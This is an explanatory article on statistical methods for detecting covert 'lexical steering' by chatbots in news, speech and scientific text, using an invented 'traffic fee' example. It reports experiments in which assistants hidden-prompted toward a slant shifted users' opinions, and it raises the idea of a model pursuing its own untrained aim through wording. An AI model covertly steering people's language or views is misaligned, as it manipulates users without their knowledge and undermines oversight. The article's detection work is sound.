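# Detecting coordinated lexical steering by AI systems through corpus statistics

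## What is lexical steering, and what traces would it leave in text?

Lexical steering means deliberately making an AI system favour some words over others to change how people speak or think. The systems discussed here are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Hundreds of millions of people talk with them and a few companies run most of them, so whoever controls a popular model could in principle expose much of the reading public to a preferred word. Outsiders can look for a shift in word use without the company's records by using corpus statistics, which are counts of words in large collections of text or transcribed speech. It is harder to establish from these counts what caused the shift.

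Lexical steering is deliberate, so a model's odd verbal habits don't count if nobody chose them, however many people pick them up. Engineers also use "steering" in a narrower sense. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) build "steering vectors", adjustments inside a model that push its output towards chosen words or word senses. Such a tool could be used for lexical steering, but it could equally be used to curb a model's flattery, one of the paper's target behaviours.

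In an invented example, a city charges drivers who enter its centre. Supporters call the charge a "traffic fee" and opponents call it a "traffic tax". When asked neutral questions about the scheme, a popular chatbot uses "traffic fee" nine times in ten. Over the next two years, "traffic fee" becomes more common in the local press, in council meetings and on the radio.

"Fee" and "tax" can name the same payment, but "fee" suggests the price of a service and "tax" suggests money taken. Most contested pairs likewise refer to the same thing with different connotations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists "the regime" versus "the government" as an example of slant through connotation, in which the sentence still appears objective.

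### Five explanations for the same rise

| Explanation | What happened to "traffic fee" | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organic change | Speakers came to prefer the term and copied it from one another | No |
| Direct use of AI-written text | People pasted chatbot prose and its habitual wording came along; their own vocabulary stayed as it was | No |
| Training artefact | Training left the model with a preference that its developers never chose, and readers picked it up | No |
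| Undisclosed instruction | The operator, the company that offers the chatbot, told the model to use the term and kept quiet about it | Yes, the operator |
| A model's own aim | The model came out of training with a goal its developers did not give it, such as building support for the scheme, and the wording serves that goal | Not the developers; the model, if "intend" is the right word |

These explanations can overlap. A word may appear in a text because someone pasted in a model's output, and the model may have preferred that word because of a training artefact. Only the undisclosed instruction and the model's own aim count as lexical steering. A developer who controls training can reward the favoured term instead of giving a literal instruction.

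That possibility depends on preference training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people, or a second model standing in for them, rate higher. This makes chatbots more helpful, but it can also change their vocabulary by accident. If raters slightly prefer a certain polished style, the model learns to use the words typical of that style more often. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this idea on one of Meta's Llama models. Xie and Alanwar (2026) review work of this kind in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and consider such training the likely source of the words that ChatGPT overuses.

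A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it. It requires no retraining, takes effect at once and can be removed just as quickly.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, show that a system prompt can change how differently a model describes men and women. They gave one Llama model a neutral prompt, and then a prompt that directed it towards stereotyped careers for men and women without acknowledging the tendency. They scored the resulting career essays by the share of sentences describing independent or achievement-oriented behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Essays about men and essays about women differed by 0.02 under the neutral prompt and by 0.34 under the biased one. The researchers then had 123 students write career essays. The gap was 0.24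 among students who worked with the biased model and 0.12 among those who had no AI help. The groups were small, with about 40 students each. The score also measures a general style of description, so the experiment does not show what happens to any single word.

### Counting words

A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for analysis. Each occurrence of a word in it is a token, so "the traffic fee is a fee" contains six tokens, two of them "fee". A lemma is the dictionary form that groups a word's inflections. "Fee" and "fees" belong to one lemma, so an analyst who counts only "fee" will miss the plural uses. Analysts need to count a two-word term like "traffic fee" as a unit.

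Suppose the corpus for March holds 1,000 local news articles of 500 words each, or 500,000 tokens. "Traffic fee" and its plural occur 40 times, in 10 of the articles. The relative frequency, the number of occurrences per fixed number of words, is 40 divided by 500,000, or 80 per million. The document frequency, the share of documents that contain the term at least once, is 1%. An April corpus of the same size also has 40 occurrences, but in 40 different articles. The relative frequency is unchanged, but the document frequency has risen to 4%. One columnist who favors the term could account for much of the March figure, while the April figure suggests wider use.

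Researchers choose between the two measures according to what they want to know. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses document frequency, the fraction of podcast episodes each month that contain a word. It counts words by stem, the part left after removing inflectional endings, so "delve", "delves" and "delving" form one series.

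Neither measure accounts for changes in the amount of news coverage. When the council votes on the scheme, journalists write more about it and use both terms more often. It therefore helps to compare rival terms by share. If March has 40 mentions of "traffic fee" and 60 of "traffic tax", the share of "fee" is 40%, and it stays at 40% if extra coverage raises both counts in proportion.

### From the model's preference to people's speech

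In the example, "traffic fee" starts as a preference inside the model, then appears in the model's output, then in text that people paste or edit, and finally in what they say without using AI. Different things can be counted at each stage.

A model's preference for one word over another is a difference in their probabilities. Someone with access to the model's internals can read how likely "fee" and "tax" are to follow "the city's new traffic". Everyone else has to estimate the preference by asking the model the same questions many times and counting how often it uses each word.

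The tally also measures output, and for this the analyst can borrow methods from research on media bias. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares model text with two-word terms typical of Democratic or Republican members of the US Congress. But a model's output depends on the user's wording. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) found that vocabulary from example paragraphs in a prompt appeared measurably in the model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a contested term in the question shifts the political stance of the reply. A resident who asks about the "traffic tax" may well get the same term back. An outsider who tests the model with neutral questions therefore learns how it tends to answer those questions, but not what it wrote in millions of private conversations.

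Text that people paste or edit enters the public record, where anyone can count it, but there it mixes with text that people wrote alone. Let *h* be the share of "fee" in what people write unaided, *m* its share in the model's output, and *a* the proportion of all mentions that come straight from the model. The share in the corpus is then

(1 − *a*)*h* + *am*

and pasting by itself moves it by *a*(*m* − *h*). With *h* at 50%, *m* at 90% and *a* at 10%, the corpus share goes from 50% to 54% although nobody's own vocabulary has changed. The same 54% would appear if nobody pasted anything and writers shifted their own usage by four points. An analyst who has only the one count cannot separate these cases.

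Other features of the text may help identify the cause. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 3,000 passages by human authors with versions that a model had improved. The improved versions had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. If "traffic fee" rises mainly in articles with these features, pasting becomes the more likely explanation, but if it rises just as much in articles without them, the rise probably has another cause.

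People can't paste chatbot text into unscripted speech, which is why Yakura and colleagues studied it. They found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", became more common in speech after its release. The measure is again the share of conversations that contain the word. Speech shows that a word has entered a person's active vocabulary, but not how it got there. A radio guest who says "traffic fee" may have taken it from the chatbot, from a newspaper article that someone drafted with the chatbot, or from a neighbour.

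### Does the choice of word change what people think?

Some of the best evidence on vocabulary alone comes from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose copy many American outlets reprint with little change. In April 2013, the AP banned the term "illegal immigrant" from its dispatches. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) compared places whose media relied more or less heavily on AP copy, before and after the ban. An earlier version, *Media persuasion through slanted language* (Djourelova, 2020), reported a 28% fall in articles using the term in AP-reliant outlets relative to others.

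Opinion also shifted slightly. *The power of word choice* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that one standard deviation more reliance on AP was associated with 0.8 percentage points less support for increasing border security, roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The volume, slant and sentiment of AP's immigration coverage did not change with the ban, which makes the wording a plausible cause. However, AP mostly stopped mentioning legal status instead of using another label, so readers lost information as well as a loaded phrase.

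Experiments on AI writing assistants have found larger effects from a stronger treatment. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Hidden prompts set it to produce arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

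In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in attitude were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% noticed when it did not.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so wholesale copying does not explain the result. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, traced ideas through 1,291 writing sessions and included interviews with 19 participants. People who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to cover that topic in the final essay, even after the analysis allowed for text they had accepted directly.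 Counting accepted words would therefore understate the assistant's influence.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran the larger follow-up, published in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in two experiments (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, on standardised testing in schools, participants' attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than the control group's. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words, and was larger than the shift from reading the same arguments as a plain list. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and warning people about the bias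 did not help. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

These results are at best suggestive about lexical steering, because the assistants supplied arguments, examples and topics along with their wording. None of the studies held the argument fixed and changed only "fee" to "tax", and they measured opinions, not the words people used later when writing alone. Yakura and colleagues tested vocabulary more directly. In their experiment, a chatbot under covert instructions used one everyday synonym over another ("mug" for "cup") and participants adopted its choice, but that choice had no political meaning. It remains unknown whether an AI system can change opinion on a policy merely by naming it differently, though the AP case gives some reason to think the effect would be real and small.

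### Three questions that need separate answers

Reports of AI-driven language change often conflate three questions: whether usage changed, whether an AI system caused the change, and whether anyone intended it.

A corpus can show whether "traffic fee" became more common, provided the texts from different months are comparable. Attributing the rise to the chatbot also requires an estimate of how common the term would have been without it, since other causes may have contributed, such as the city reprinting its road signs the same spring. Even a firm causal link would not show whether the rise was intended, because a training artefact and a secret instruction could give the model the same preference and spread the term in the same way. Direct evidence of intention would come from system prompts, training records and the testimony of the people involved.

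An organization can choose its words deliberately without intending to change public opinion. AP clearly meant to remove a term from its copy, and its guidelines recorded the decision, but this doesn't show that AP meant to lower support for border security. An operator who tells a chatbot to prefer "traffic fee" might be trying to win over the public, which would be lexical steering, or just following the city's official terminology, which would not.

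The recent research literature appears to contain no documented case of covert, coordinated lexical steering through AI systems, in which several systems or operators shift the same words because of a shared plan. In the experiments above, the researchers introduced the slant themselves. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because an operator's instructions may leave no public trace and much of the work on AI vocabulary has followed style words such as "delve". A deliberate campaign would more likely choose a term tied to subject matter, such as "traffic fee".

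## How do analysts detect that a word's use has changed abnormally?

Word frequencies change all the time, so a rise in "traffic fee" is abnormal only relative to how common the term would otherwise have been, which is called its counterfactual frequency. Detection methods differ in how they estimate this frequency and in whether the analyst must specify beforehand when the change happened.

### Excess vocabulary

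Epidemiologists measured the toll of COVID-19 by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They calculated each word's document frequency for each year from 2010 to 2024, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

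The observed frequency in 2024 is *p*. The projected frequency, *q*, comes from the word's course in 2021 and 2022:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula adds two more years of growth at the latest yearly rate. The researchers left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. If a word was declining, the formula keeps it level instead of extending the decline, which lowers the estimate of any later excess.

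Analysts then compare *p* and *q* using the gap, δ = *p* − *q*, and the ratio, *r* = *p*/*q*. Invented figures for two terms in a city's local press show why they need both.

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | Projected 2024 (*q*) | Observed 2024 (*p*) | Gap δ | Ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "residents" | 30.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 0.020 | 1.06 |
| "traffic fee" | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.65% | 0.0052 | 5.0 |

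The ratio of observed to expected frequency can understate a change in a common word. "Residents" appeared in 2,000 more articles per 100,000 than expected, but its ratio was only 1.06, and a word already expected in a third of all articles can at most triple. The difference between the two frequencies can understate a change in a less common term. "Traffic fee" gained only 520 articles per 100,000 but was five times as common as projected. Ratios can also exaggerate changes in very rare words, since a term expected in two articles and found in eight has a ratio of 4. Kobak and colleagues therefore considered only words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024, which left 26,657 words.

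They called a word "excess" if δ was above 0.01 or if

log₁₀ *r* > −(log₁₀ 2 / 4) × log₁₀ *p*

The second condition requires a higher ratio for rarer words. The ratio must be above 2 for a word found in one abstract in 10,000, and above 1.41 for a word found in one in 100. In the invented example, "residents" qualifies only by its gap and "traffic fee" only by its ratio. The researchers chose both cut-offs so that most words in the years before the pandemic fell well below them. Because the cut-offs are based on what was normal in biomedical abstracts, someone who studies newspapers would have to set new ones.

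In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28.0 and "underscores" 13.8. Among common words, "potential" had a gap of 0.052 and "crucial" 0.037. To find out whether such jumps happen every year, Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on each year from 2013. "Ebola" reached a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 in 2017, so a ratio as high as that of "delves" was not new. But no word had a gap above 0.01 in any year from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic then produced ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to 0.06. There were 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024, or 180 and 343 if forms of the same word, such as "delve" and "delves", are counted together.

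The kind of word changed as well. The researchers sorted all 900 excess words by hand, without seeing the year each came from, into content words, which belong to a subject, and style words, which convey manner more than subject matter. The pandemic's excess words were nearly all content words, such as "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were nearly all style words (379 of them), two-thirds of which were verbs. An epidemic explains "remdesivir", but no medical event explains why so many authors began to write "delves" at once. This contrast is better evidence of something unusual than any single ratio, because it would hold even with a fairly large error in *q*.

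The gap also gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a language model had processed. As with pasted text in the "traffic fee" example, processed abstracts raise the overall fraction of abstracts containing the word by δ = *a*(*m* − *q*), where *a* is the share of abstracts that were processed, *m* is the fraction of those that contain the word, and *q* is the fraction of all other abstracts that do. Since *m* − *q* cannot exceed 1, δ cannot exceed *a*. The gap of 0.052 for "potential" therefore implies that at least 5.2% of abstracts went through a model.

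Kobak and colleagues got a higher bound by calculating the same gap for abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6% and a group of ten common ones gave 13.4%, which they averaged to 13.5%. The close match eases suspicion about the common words, which they picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible, because an automatic rule picked the rarer ones. The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and 41% for computation papers from China.

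All of this assumes that the extra words came directly from a model. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may also have adopted the words in their own writing, but expect this effect to be much smaller and slower. If they are wrong, 13.5% is no longer a lower bound on AI-processed abstracts, though it still measures the change in vocabulary.

### The projection matters

A projection based on two years of data follows recent trends closely, but it also magnifies chance fluctuations. If "traffic fee" had appeared in 0.14% of articles in 2022 instead of 0.11%, the projection for 2024 would be 0.22% and the ratio would drop from 5 to 3.

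In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer (2026) used a longer baseline for 149,452 engineering abstracts. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2010 to 2022 and extended it. "Sustainable" and "underscore" had similar expected frequencies. "Sustainable" never departed from its line by more than 96%, while "underscore" was about 2,600% above its line in 2025. The 32 largest gaps since 2005 all occurred in 2024 and 2025.

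Sanger and Maurer estimate that models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Their calculation is less cautious than the one behind the biomedical estimate, although the 2024 figures look similar. For the final estimate, they compared 2024 and 2025 with the actual word frequencies of 2022, not the projected ones, so the result includes any growth that would have happened anyway. They note that many of these words were already becoming more common. They also chose the word groups that best separated the later years from 2022, which tends to inflate the difference in a smaller corpus.

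*Beyond Via* (2026) fits a straight line to word use in the years before language models and attributes later departures from that line to the models. The estimate therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed the trend after 2022. Synthetic controls depend less on the assumption of a straight line because they build the projection from unaffected series.

### A break at a date fixed in advance

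A gap or a ratio doesn't show whether a departure is large compared with a word's usual movement from year to year. Segmented regression tests this. The analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, called the knot or breakpoint, and tests whether the slope changes there:

*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁(*t* − 2015) + β₂ max(0, *t* − 2022) + error

Here *y*ₜ is the word's frequency in year *t*, and β₁ is its yearly change up to 2022. β₂ multiplies a variable that is zero until 2022 and then grows by one each year, so β₂ is the change in slope. If a word gains 2 uses per million each year until 2022 and 10 per million each year afterwards, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8. The test compares β₂ with the scatter of the data around the two lines.

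Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, applied the method to about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. They merged inflections of the 20,000 most common English words into 14,484 lemmas. Of these, 796 surged after 2022, including "establish" and "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", the best-known of these, was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

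Most earlier studies used only abstracts, which authors might be more inclined to polish with a chatbot. In computer science, mathematics and physics papers, Bekkerman and colleagues found that a set of surge words became 128% more frequent in abstracts and 131% more frequent in the main text. Abstracts used these words about twice as often throughout the period, so the earlier studies overstate how common the words are but apparently not how much their use grew. Across the five disciplines, the changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

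Of the lemmas the researchers tested, 1,066 (7%) changed. They call the affected vocabulary negligible next to the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers they studied, but they didn't test most of those words.

A trend line with one knot has only one slope after 2022, so it poorly fits a word like "delve", which rose and then fell. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) identifies such words with a rule based on quarterly frequencies over three years. The peak must be at least 1.5 times the first quarter's frequency, the last quarter must be at most 95% of the peak, and the series may change direction no more than four times. The last condition excludes words whose frequency only fluctuates.

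Bekkerman and colleagues fixed the breakpoint at 2022 in advance, because ChatGPT came out that November. Each word therefore needs only one test, and its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed, can be interpreted in the usual way. But a significant β₂ could also result from a change in another year. A word whose slope changed in 2020, during the pandemic, could also have a different average slope before and after 2022. A placebo test checks for this problem by moving the breakpoint to years when no change is expected. The researchers did this for 2017 to 2021 and found no significant break in 25 tests, though these tests concerned the diversity of papers' topics, not individual lemmas.

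Some analysts choose the date of a change after seeing the data. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) drew up about 1,000 candidate words and kept only those whose graphs showed a clear step in 2024. This is a reasonable way to compile a list of marker words, but the list isn't evidence that vocabulary changed in 2024 in particular, because the selection removed words that changed at other times.

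### When nobody knows the date

Unlike ChatGPT's release, an undisclosed instruction in a system prompt would have no public date, so an analyst has to test many dates and keep the one with the best score. This makes false positives more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The analyst therefore has to compare the best score with the best scores that the same search finds in data where nothing changed.

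Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014) presented an early method for detecting changes in a word's use in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*. They first express each word's value in each period relative to the whole vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all words. For every possible date, they subtract the word's average before that date from its average after it. They then shuffle the periods many times. The *p*-value for a date is the share of shuffled series with a larger difference at that date.

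This method has two weaknesses. The algorithm reports the smallest *p*-value among the eligible dates, and choosing the best of many results can again make a chance variation look significant. Shuffling also assumes the order of the periods is arbitrary when nothing has changed, so a word whose use has risen steadily for a century can appear to have changed suddenly in the middle.

Analysts can try three other approaches on the same invented figures, the monthly frequency of "traffic fee" per million words from January to August: 82, 77, 84, 91, 88, 96, 93 and 97.

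Penalised segmentation divides the series into stretches with a constant level. It chooses the breaks that minimise the sum of squared distances from those levels plus a fixed penalty for each break. With no break, the level is the average, 88.5, and the sum of squared distances is 350. A break between March and April gives levels of 81 and 93 and reduces the sum to 80. With a penalty of 100, the total is 180, which is below 350, so the method keeps the break. The best second break, between May and June, would reduce the sum only to 39, for a total of 239, so the method rejects it. With a penalty of 30, it would keep both. The number of changes an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the penalty, and placebo series are a good way to set it.

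Bayesian change-point models give a probability for each possible date of a change instead of a single date. The analyst assigns each date a probability beforehand, calculates how well it would account for the data, and multiplies the two. Suppose the level changed once, from 81 to 93, that monthly noise has a standard deviation of 5, and that every month from February on was equally likely to be the first at the new level. The model then gives April 68%, March 16%, May 10% and June 6%. An analyst matching the change to an event, such as a chatbot update, needs this spread. Full models also estimate the levels and the noise, and allow for no change. "Online" versions update the probabilities as each month's data arrive.

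The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, was designed for monitoring. It adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this month's frequency, μ is the expected level, and *k* is an allowance for harmless variation, often half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it. The example below uses a μ of 80, a *k* of 5 and an alarm threshold of 30.

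| Month | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency *x*ₜ | 82 | 77 | 84 | 91 | 88 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| *x*ₜ − 85 | −3 | −8 | −1 | +6 | +3 | +11 | +8 | +12 |
| Sum *S*ₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 28 | 40 |

The sum triggers an alarm in August. It was last at zero in March, so the analyst estimates that the rise began in April. No single month stands out, and a rule that waited for a frequency of 100 would have missed the change. Raising the sum's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. To catch a fall in "traffic tax", the analyst runs a second sum that accumulates shortfalls instead of excesses.

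Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-point analysis of textual data*, use a different cumulative sum to look back over a finished corpus. For a single word it is

*d*ₖ = *C*ₖ − (*M*ₖ / *M*) × *C*

where *C*ₖ is the number of times the word occurs up to month *k*, *M*ₖ is the amount of text up to then, and *C* and *M* are the totals for the whole period. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times in 10 million words of text. If its use never changed, the first 4 million should contain about 400 occurrences. If they contain only 310, *d*ₖ is −90, or 5.8 standard deviations if every word is an independent draw. The procedure finds the month where this standardised difference is largest. Milošević and Perovic worked out how large the maximum tends to be when nothing has changed, so their threshold already allows for the search over dates.

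When a collection grows quickly, its early months contain much less text than its later ones, so it helps to measure progress in words of text instead of months. The full method follows several words at once. Milošević and Perovic applied it to 68,542 machine learning abstracts from 2007 to 2025 and found several changes in word use. They used binary segmentation, which finds the strongest break, splits the series there, and searches each part again.

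### Where false alarms come from

The threshold is strictly valid only if words occur independently of one another, but an article that mentions "traffic fee" once will probably mention it again. Counts therefore vary more than they would if occurrences were independent, which statisticians call overdispersion.

If a term averages 40 independent occurrences a month, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 6.3, and a rise to 60 is more than three standard deviations. If the term comes in clusters of four, as when ten articles each use it four times, the standard deviation doubles to about 12.6. The same rise is then 1.6 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The same clustering would reduce the shortfall in the earlier example from 5.8 standard deviations to 2.9.

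The usual remedy is to resample whole documents instead of single words. The analyst draws articles at random from the entire period, assigns them to months and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. Each article's repeated words stay together, so the resulting threshold accounts for clustering. In simulations by Milošević and Perovic, this gave more reliable results than the formula when documents differed in vocabulary. Document frequency also helps because it ignores repeats within an article.

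Clusters can be larger than a document, though. An earlier version of the excess-vocabulary study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), found that "mitogenome" was an excess word in 2016 mainly because of one journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*. An analyst of local news would likewise need to check whether a rise depends on one newspaper, for example by recalculating the rise without each newspaper in turn.

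Testing thousands of words at once also produces false alarms. Bekkerman and colleagues describe a correction for testing five disciplines but none for testing 14,484 lemmas, and they do not give the threshold that each lemma had to pass. At the 5% level, about 724 lemmas would pass by chance even if no word had changed, and roughly half of these should be declines. The study found only 199 declines, so its threshold was probably stricter than 5%. The excess of surges over declines suggests real change, but it is unclear how many of the 796 surges are due to chance.

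The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14,484 lemmas, a word's *p*-value must fall below about 0.0000035, which rarely happens with only eleven yearly data points. Many analysts prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words they flag. The standard procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. To keep the rate at 5%, the limit for the hundredth-smallest would be 0.05 × 100 / 14,484, or about 0.00035. As a further safeguard, analysts can find candidate words in one half of the corpus and test them in the other.

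Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. If a CUSUM gives a false alarm for each word once every 100 months on average, an analyst who tracks 10,000 words should expect about 100 false alarms a month.

In very large corpora, however, most "significant" words may have changed in some real but unimportant way. Miletić and Falk compared word counts in computational linguistics papers from 2020–2022 with those from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, about 100 million tokens in each period. Of the 71,993 words common to both, 9,353, or 13%, changed significantly. Their measure, the log-likelihood score, compares the observed counts (*O*) with the counts expected if the word were equally frequent in both periods (*E*):

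*G*² = 2 × [*O*₁ ln(*O*₁/*E*₁) + *O*₂ ln(*O*₂/*E*₂)]

A word counted as significant if its score exceeded 15.13, which independent draws would do about once in 10,000 tests. Chance should thus have produced about seven significant words, so multiple testing cannot explain 9,353. But the threshold is easy to pass with this much text. A word that rises from 10 to 12 occurrences per million tokens scores 18.2 if the two samples have 100 million tokens each, but only 1.8 if they have 10 million each. The test also treats each token as independent, so one paper that repeats a technical term 200 times counts as 200 pieces of evidence.

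Of the changes, 55% were rises and 45% were drops. This near-balance is weak evidence about the cause. Relative frequencies add up to a fixed total, so when some words gain share, others must lose it, though not necessarily the same number of words. The result is also consistent with the lopsided figures from Bekkerman and colleagues, who tested for something else. A word that rose steadily from 2015 to 2025 would be more frequent in the later period, and so might pass the log-likelihood test, even though its slope did not change in 2022.

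Sample size had the same effect when Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much pairs of papers differed in their terminology. Using 5.5 million comparisons, they found a significant change of slope after 2022 in all five disciplines, with *p* below 0.0002. The result was the same when they tested for a change at an arbitrary earlier year, such as 2019. The estimated shift was about 0.06% of the baseline. Millions of comparisons give a very precise average for each year, but they cover only eleven years, and a new trend has to exceed the ordinary differences between years. When the researchers used the eleven yearly averages instead, only computer science still showed a significant change, and that disappeared when they weighted each year by its precision. A report of abnormal change therefore needs the effect size and tests at placebo dates as well as a *p*-value.

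None of these corrections helps if the corpus's mix of sources has changed. Suppose newspapers use "traffic fee" 50 times per million words and radio programmes use it 150 times. If radio makes up 20% of the corpus one year and 40% the next, the overall frequency rises from 70 to 90 per million even though usage has not changed in either. Analysts can avoid this error by analysing each source separately or keeping the mix constant. Miletić and Falk, for instance, kept only papers from conferences and other events that took place in both periods.

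Word frequencies can change because a journal changes its format. When a journal starts including a copyright notice in its abstracts, for example, the words in that notice suddenly become more common. Kobak and colleagues therefore removed copyright notices, citation instructions and similar text from 286,744 abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues found an apparent fall in the diversity of health and life science papers after 2022, but most of it disappeared once they filtered out 105 stock terms, such as "creative commons" and "competing interests".

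Changes of topic are harder to remove. Miletić and Falk found that "embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common as their field turned to newer methods, while style also shifted, for example from "use" to "utilize". To separate the two kinds of change, they checked which of these words also became more or less common in their model-improved passages, where the topic stayed the same. Almost all the words that did were general ones. Kobak and colleagues instead sorted words into topic and style by hand. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* uses a language model to sort them, with a prompt that already lists "delve" and "crucial" as examples of style.

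Studies of AI-assisted writing usually discard content words, which is sensible if the aim is to estimate how many authors use a chatbot. A search for lexical steering has to keep them, because the steered term may itself be made of content words, as "traffic fee" is. To allow for changes in how much the topic is covered, the analyst can apply the same methods to "traffic fee" as a share of all uses of "traffic fee" and "traffic tax", though a new style guide at one large newspaper could still change that share.

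## How can a change in human language be traced to AI systems?

A change point shows when the use of "traffic fee" shifted, but something other than a chatbot could have caused the shift. Before attributing it to the chatbot, an analyst needs evidence from the model's own output that it favours the term. Use of the term also has to diverge from a credible estimate of what it would have been without the model, and only after people started using the model. Finally, the divergence should be larger for words the model favours more strongly, and among people who see more of its output.

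The July 2026 version of the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues is a serious attempt to meet all these conditions. Infobae's *Estudio advierte que usar ChatGPT está cambiando la forma de ser* (2026) describes an earlier version, which used more than 280,000 academic YouTube videos. It reports that "delve", "realm" and similar words became 35–51% more frequent in these videos within 18 months of ChatGPT's release. Speakers often read academic talks from a script, which a chatbot may have helped to write, so the new version relies mainly on podcasts.

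### Does the model favour the word?

Asking a chatbot which words it overuses is unreliable. Thelwall and Kousha (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini this question in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* The suggestions included "thus", "moreover", "furthermore" and "importantly", all of which became less common in research articles between 2021 and 2025.

The analyst also cannot infer an AI system's word preferences from the change in human usage. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) found in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* that "amendment" became almost 64% less frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. But when they had ChatGPT rewrite abstracts from 2020, it used the word more often than the human authors had. Imitation of ChatGPT therefore probably did not cause the decline.

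Yakura and colleagues measured preference by having OpenAI's models polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts that people had written. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. A word's GPT score is

ln(*p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ)) − ln(*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ))

where *p*ₕ is the share of human originals containing the word and *p*ₑ is the share of edited versions. A word found in 1% of originals and 20% of edited versions scores 3.2, and a word that editing neither adds nor removes scores zero. The researchers didn't know which models and prompts people used most, so they calculated the score under 1,000 random weightings and took the median.

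"Delve" scored above 4, which means that editing multiplied the odds of finding it by more than 50. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. The score covers only GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT until May 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses "delve" slightly less than human authors do.

### Finding speech that nobody scripted

Yakura and colleagues began with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking, then used a classifier to remove episodes that sounded scripted. They trained it on clips from 399 episodes. Three people who did not know the study's purpose had rated the clips, treating hesitations, repetitions and filler words as signs of spontaneous speech. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted speech probably remains among the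 824,634 episodes that passed.

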